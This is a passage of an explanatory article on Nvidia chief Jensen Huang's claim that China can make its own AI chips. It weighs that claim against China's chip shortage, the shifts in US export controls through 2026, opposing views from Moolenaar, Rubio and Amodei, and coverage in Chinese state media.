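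The earlier fall in Nvidia's share from 95% to 50% is better evidence for Huang, because Nvidia could still sell weakened chips in China for most of that time and some customers chose Chinese ones. But many of the Ascend chips they bought from Huawei in 2024 and early 2025 probably had processors that Huawei had designed but TSMC had made in Taiwan.

### The shortage in late 2026

Chinese companies want many more AI chips than they can get. Huawei's 910C had sold out by August, and domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200s, according to Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*. SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. By November, it was running at 98% and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, an analyst told Kok and colleagues.

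The 98% figure needs some care because SMIC also makes many older kinds of chip. A full factory reflects strong demand as much as weak supply, and AI chips are scarce in other countries too. But SMIC cannot expand quickly. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026) reported that some of SMIC's equipment orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive.

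Chinese firms have made up part of the shortfall by renting computing power abroad. Hutong estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to them. Before new US restrictions on such rentals in November, the Institute for Progress projected that these centres would offer Chinese firms the equivalent of about a million H100s by the end of 2026. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output for the year. Restricted Nvidia chips have also reached China itself. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the power the chips draw.

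Losing the overseas capacity would hurt Chinese AI companies. Tencent said reduced access could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model, and its president, Martin Lau, told investors, "It sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Moonshot, a Chinese AI start-up, usually leaves six months between major releases but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

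Chinese production should grow a lot as CXMT makes more HBM, although Nvidia is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, roughly half to three-quarters of what Nvidia is shipping in 2026.

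## How was the remark used in Washington and in China?

In Washington, the claim that China can make its own AI chips became part of the argument for selling American chips to China. The Trump administration accepted much of that argument in 2025, but by December 2026 the US was tightening its rules again and Nvidia had halted its main shipments to China. In China, the best-documented coverage is of comments Huang made the week before this remark, especially his statement that the export controls were "a failure".

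Nobody has shown that Huang's remark on the earnings call changed any policy. He repeated the argument for a year and a half in interviews, in meetings with Trump and senators, and finally in statements to Congress.

### From Chinese chips to American sales

The argument is that China can make AI chips, so a ban does not deprive it of them. Instead, the ban gives Huawei a market without American competitors, where it can earn money, improve its chips and win over developers. The conclusion is that the US should sell to China and keep those developers on American technology. Nvidia would make billions of dollars from these sales, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

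An early step in the argument is wrong, because China can make some chips and still be short of them, so a ban can do it a lot of harm. Huang has sometimes avoided this problem by making a stronger claim. In May 2026 he said that "China obviously has all the chips they need" and that this was why it did not need Nvidia's, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026). He also said that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology.

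If China had all the chips it needed, a ban would take nothing away, but lifting the ban would do little to keep China on American technology, because it would buy few American chips anyway. The claim that China has enough chips is also hard to reconcile with the shortage there. Huang may have been thinking partly of the armed forces, because he went on to say that China had "more than ample" technology for national security. That is more plausible, since a military probably needs far fewer chips than Alibaba and Tencent do, and the government can give it priority. If it is true, the controls cannot keep AI chips from the Chinese military, but they could still hold back Chinese AI companies.

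The smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China suggests that Huawei cannot supply all the chips Chinese companies want, since they would otherwise have little reason to take the risk. Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream*, cited estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. Huang told the same committee in December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

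Huang replies that the contest is over which platform developers use. In November 2025 he said it was vital for America to win by "winning developers worldwide", according to Tom's Hardware (2025). On this view, strong demand for Nvidia's chips is a reason to sell them before Chinese developers learn to manage without them. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared the strategy to that of a drug dealer who tries to "hook" the customer and then uses the power this brings.

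This reply is reasonable, because some of the demand surely comes from Nvidia's software. But it holds only if Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips, and Huang said the opposite in May 2026.

### Who is protecting Huawei's market?

Huang's favourite precedent is 5G, the mobile network technology. In December 2025, he said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the US policy people thought had isolated Huawei in China had given the company a billion phone users to itself. By his account, Huawei used that market to grow, then exported its equipment to countries in the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad (CSIS, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025).

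The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a captive market helps a company only if the company can supply it. Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home, so each Ascend chip it exports leaves one fewer for Chinese customers.

Huang based his case on growth, saying at the same event that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20–30%, so it would not take long to catch up. At those rates, a producer starting from 4% of Nvidia's output would take about seven years to catch up. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind first if it can use only Chinese memory.

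The Chinese government also protects Huawei. Huang joked at the event that Nvidia must be the first company "that has been banned on both sides". Washington's permission will not be enough for Nvidia to sell in China if Beijing wants to reserve customers for Huawei.

Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, goes further, pointing out that China built world-leading industries in solar panels, batteries, electric cars and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. In his view, relaxing the chip controls would "subsidize" China's drive for self-reliance. His examples show that China does not need export controls as a motive, but the controls can still add to that motive. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia plainly have more reason to put up with Huawei's software.

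### Permission from Washington, resistance from Beijing

The first reversal came on 15 July 2025, seven weeks after the earnings call, when Huang announced that the US would grant licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, a blunter version of Huang's platform argument. That same month, the White House published an AI plan that called for denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries.

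In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. This was an odd condition for a national security control, because the payment would not reduce any danger the H20 posed in Chinese hands.

Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

Huang was back in Washington on 3 December 2025. The National (2025) reported that he met members of the Senate Banking Committee to push for removing a provision that would have made it even harder to sell chips to China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said he should testify in public and under oath instead, and he did testify in public to the committee exactly a year later. At CSIS on the day of the 2025 meeting, he came close to repeating his remark from May: "Anybody who thinks China can't manufacture is missing a big idea." But he also said the US was "generations ahead"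 on chips, which he had left out in May.

Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, the following week. Chinese capability influenced policy most clearly in this decision. According to a Bloomberg report quoted by the House Select Committee on China, White House officials had focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and found that it performed as well as Nvidia's comparable system. They had also considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. A version of Huang's argument reached the White House, but the report credits Huawei's product and the production estimates, which were well above Epoch AI's.

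The Commerce Department attached conditions, including enough supply for American buyers. According to Feith, China had still not received any H200s by April 2026. He thought Chinese resistance might be as much the reason as American discipline. Some officials in Beijing may have wanted laboratories to depend on Huawei, while others may have been holding out for Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

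Nvidia's filings support the first explanation, at least in part. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported that Chinese restrictions had kept Nvidia from selling as many H200s as its licences allowed. Those shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July.

Sales then picked up, so Beijing evidently had not closed the market completely. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the following quarter, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). That is about half its H20 sales in the quarter of the April 2025 ban.

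The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule in May 2025 and did not replace it. Feith said this appeared to let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore buy Blackwell chips that their parent companies could not. On 31 May 2026, BIS said that such sales needed a licence.

Policy tightened further in November, while Nvidia was in turmoil.

- 12 November: Huang resigned, and Colette Kress took over as interim chief executive.
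- 16 November: The US announced that overseas data centres would need licences in certain cases to rent computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November.
- 17 November: Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper products to China, including the H200. It expected no revenue from data-centre computing there in the following quarter.
- 23 November: Nvidia reinstated Huang. Trump, who had called for his return, said the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pulls off an unlikely comeback*.

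The rule on rentals is a serious test of Huang's argument, because losing access to overseas data centres would hardly matter if Chinese companies had all the chips they needed. The prospect worried both Tencent and Moonshot.

Huang restated his case in writing to two House committees on 1 December, arguing that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he added. He accepted that national security must set limits, as reported in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

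Two days later, Huang was more cautious in his written statement to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He still wanted the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology, but he did not mention Huawei or China's ability to make chips. He did write that China "wants access to the most sophisticated AI chips", which is more or less what his opponents had been saying.

### What his opponents say

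John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, accepts that China has AI chips. In a letter to Lutnick four days after Trump approved the H200, he objected that officials were comparing single systems, when the "decisive factor" in advanced AI is a country's total computing power. He thought China was far behind on that measure and feared the approval could give it millions of chips better than its own. He asked for the analysis behind the decision. In November 2026 he also said he wanted to know what had influenced Nvidia's philosophy and, through it, US export controls.

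Secretary of State Marco Rubio has focused on the machines that make chips. He told a Senate committee in June 2026 that controls on this equipment were crucial to America's technological edge, according to *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne. He said of America's lead in AI that "it has to be sustained". Huang's remark does little to weaken this position, which assumes that China could use such machines.

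Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees with Huang most directly. He agrees that China will build its own chip industry whatever the US does, but draws the opposite conclusion. In a January 2026 essay, also quoted by AsiaOne, he wrote that this would take China many years and that selling it chips in the meantime was "giving them a big boost". He did not believe the US could get China "addicted" to American chips, because China was determined to replace them. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so Amodei has a commercial interest too.

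Much of this dispute is about timing. Amodei has a fast contest in mind, in which the next few years of AI matter most. In that case, computing power sold to China now could do more harm than a strong Huawei would do in the 2030s. Huang, in comparing AI with 5G, assumes that it will spread slowly, as computers and mobile networks did. If so, the platform that developers settle on could matter more than a few years' lead.

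Beijing's behaviour supports Amodei on one point. It restricted purchases of the H200 even while Chinese companies were short of chips, which suggests that it saw the danger of dependence and was willing to accept a shortage to avoid it. But $2.4 billion of sales in one quarter suggests that there were limits to the shortage it would accept.

### What Chinese media quoted

Chinese state media could cite Huang as an American chief executive who said that American policy had failed. *US gov AI chip export controls fail, says Nvidia chief* (Ma, 2025) covered his Taipei press session the same day for China Daily, the government's main English-language newspaper. The article includes his "failure" line, reports Nvidia's loss of market share, and names Huawei as a company that Chinese buyers had turned to. It leaves out why this bothered Huang, who wanted China to stay on American technology, so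 he sounds like a neutral judge of the policy, or even a supporter of Chinese self-reliance.

A day earlier, Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, had been fairer to him. Its article on his Stratechery interview, *黄仁勋:美国芯片管制完全错误* ("Jensen Huang: US chip controls are completely wrong", 2025), quoted him calling Huawei a world-class technology company and saying that holding others back only makes them try harder. But it also reported that he wanted the US to win and to speed up the world's adoption of American technology before it was too late, so readers could see that he shared the goal of US policy while criticising its method.

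The article then described a dispute over Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS had first announced that using them anywhere in the world violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning about the risks. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the US was interfering even when Chinese companies used Chinese chips in China. Huang's criticism, placed beside this complaint, read like support for the ministry's position.

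Both articles appeared before 28 May, so they cannot show how Chinese media received the sentence about AI chips. There is little evidence that Chinese media celebrated it. Finet, the Hong Kong financial site, translated it, but that was routine coverage of a results call. Mainland outlets may well have made more of it. The "failure" line was easier to use because it was short and condemned the policy outright.

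On 20 July 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster, CCTV, showed an interview with Huang, which Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated. "If we're not here, Huawei will find a way", he said, and there was "every reason to respect and admire" the company's achievements. He makes much the same claim in Washington, but there he presents Huawei's strength as a threat that American sales could contain, rather than as something to admire.

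The Global Times published a more sober article on 23 November 2026, hours before Nvidia reinstated Huang. It quoted experts who said that US officials were using the controversy around him as a pretext for tighter controls, but who claimed less for Chinese chips than Huang had in May. Huo Jianguo, a trade specialist, said that domestic chips could replace "some of their foreign counterparts". Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, said that Ascend chips could handle many of the tasks involved in running a trained model. He said that training the next generation of leading models would be harder, because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. He thought companies could keep their current operations going for six to twelve months on the H20s and H200s they already had.

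Chen also gave some support to Huang's platform argument. He said the longer-term risk for Nvidia is that Chinese developers will adapt their software to domestic chips and no longer depend on CUDA, the software that ties them to Nvidia's chips.

### The supposed leaked speech

In November 2025, a supposedly leaked speech by Huang circulated with figures for Huawei's output. Nobody has verified the text, so the figures are not evidence of what Huawei can make or what Huang believes.

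The Financial Times actually reported a different remark by Huang that month, that "China is going to win the AI race". He pointed to China's cheaper energy and lighter regulation. He soon softened the claim, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind" America.

At CSIS a month later, Huang called the quotation "a very good headline" that had lost its context. He said China had twice as much energy as the US, built data centres faster and was well ahead in open models, while the US was about six months ahead in its best models and generations ahead in chips.
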